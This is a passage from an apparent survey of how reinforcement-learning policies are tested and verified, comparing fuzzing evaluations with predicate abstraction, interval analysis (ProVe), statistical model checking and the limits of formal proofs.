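Eisenhut and colleagues' comparison of selected policies excludes even more, because it uses only tasks that all the compared policies solve from the initial state. In Sokoban, this left an average of five tasks with 458 pool states. The test score's advantage in bug rate there, 33.9 against 34.6 per cent, is about three states. The requirement makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the tasks on which the policies differ most.

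A time limit shows what a tester can achieve on a given computer, while a limit on the number of tests shows how useful each test is. The MDPFuzz replication used both limits, which makes its conclusion more convincing than if it had used only one.

### What verification can establish

Verification tries to prove that a policy satisfies a requirement from every state in a specified set, including states that no fuzzer has generated, so a successful proof involves no sampling error. If the requirement doesn't hold, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is useful in the same way as a failed test. If the verifier runs out of time, it doesn't establish whether the requirement holds.

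The review of verification methods by Mazouni and colleagues describes several ways to cover many states at once. One of them, predicate abstraction, groups states by yes-or-no statements, such as "the car is in the left lane", and checks which groups the policy can reach. If no reachable group contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe. But grouping states can make impossible runs seem possible, so a safe policy may fail the check. The version in the review also requires the network's weights, a formal model of the task and statements chosen by hand.

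Interval analysis divides the possible inputs into boxes and calculates the range of the network's outputs for each box. For example, if the score for braking is always between 0.6 and 0.9 and the score for accelerating is between 0.1 and 0.5, the policy brakes everywhere in the box. If the ranges overlap, the program splits the box and recalculates them. ProVe, a tool that works this way, also calculates what share of the input area violates a requirement. This share has no sampling error, but like an unweighted bug count, it doesn't account for how often the inputs occur. It also concerns single decisions, and ProVe calculates it without a model of how the environment responds to them.

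Statistical model checking lies between testing and verification. It treats the policy as a black box but samples the runs from a formal model. Under a standard bound, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. The result can show that failures are probably rare, but cannot rule them out. Researchers have also used the method to guide training.

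A proof covers only the stated requirement. On the ring, a program could prove that always stepping up reaches cell 0 from every cell in at most five steps. This rules out qualitative bugs, but the policy still has quantitative bugs in cells 1 and 2. To rule out quantitative bugs in a policy, the program would have to show that no shorter plan exists from any cell. For a large task, this is even harder than optimal planning from one state. A proof also applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a slippery floor if every step succeeds in the model.
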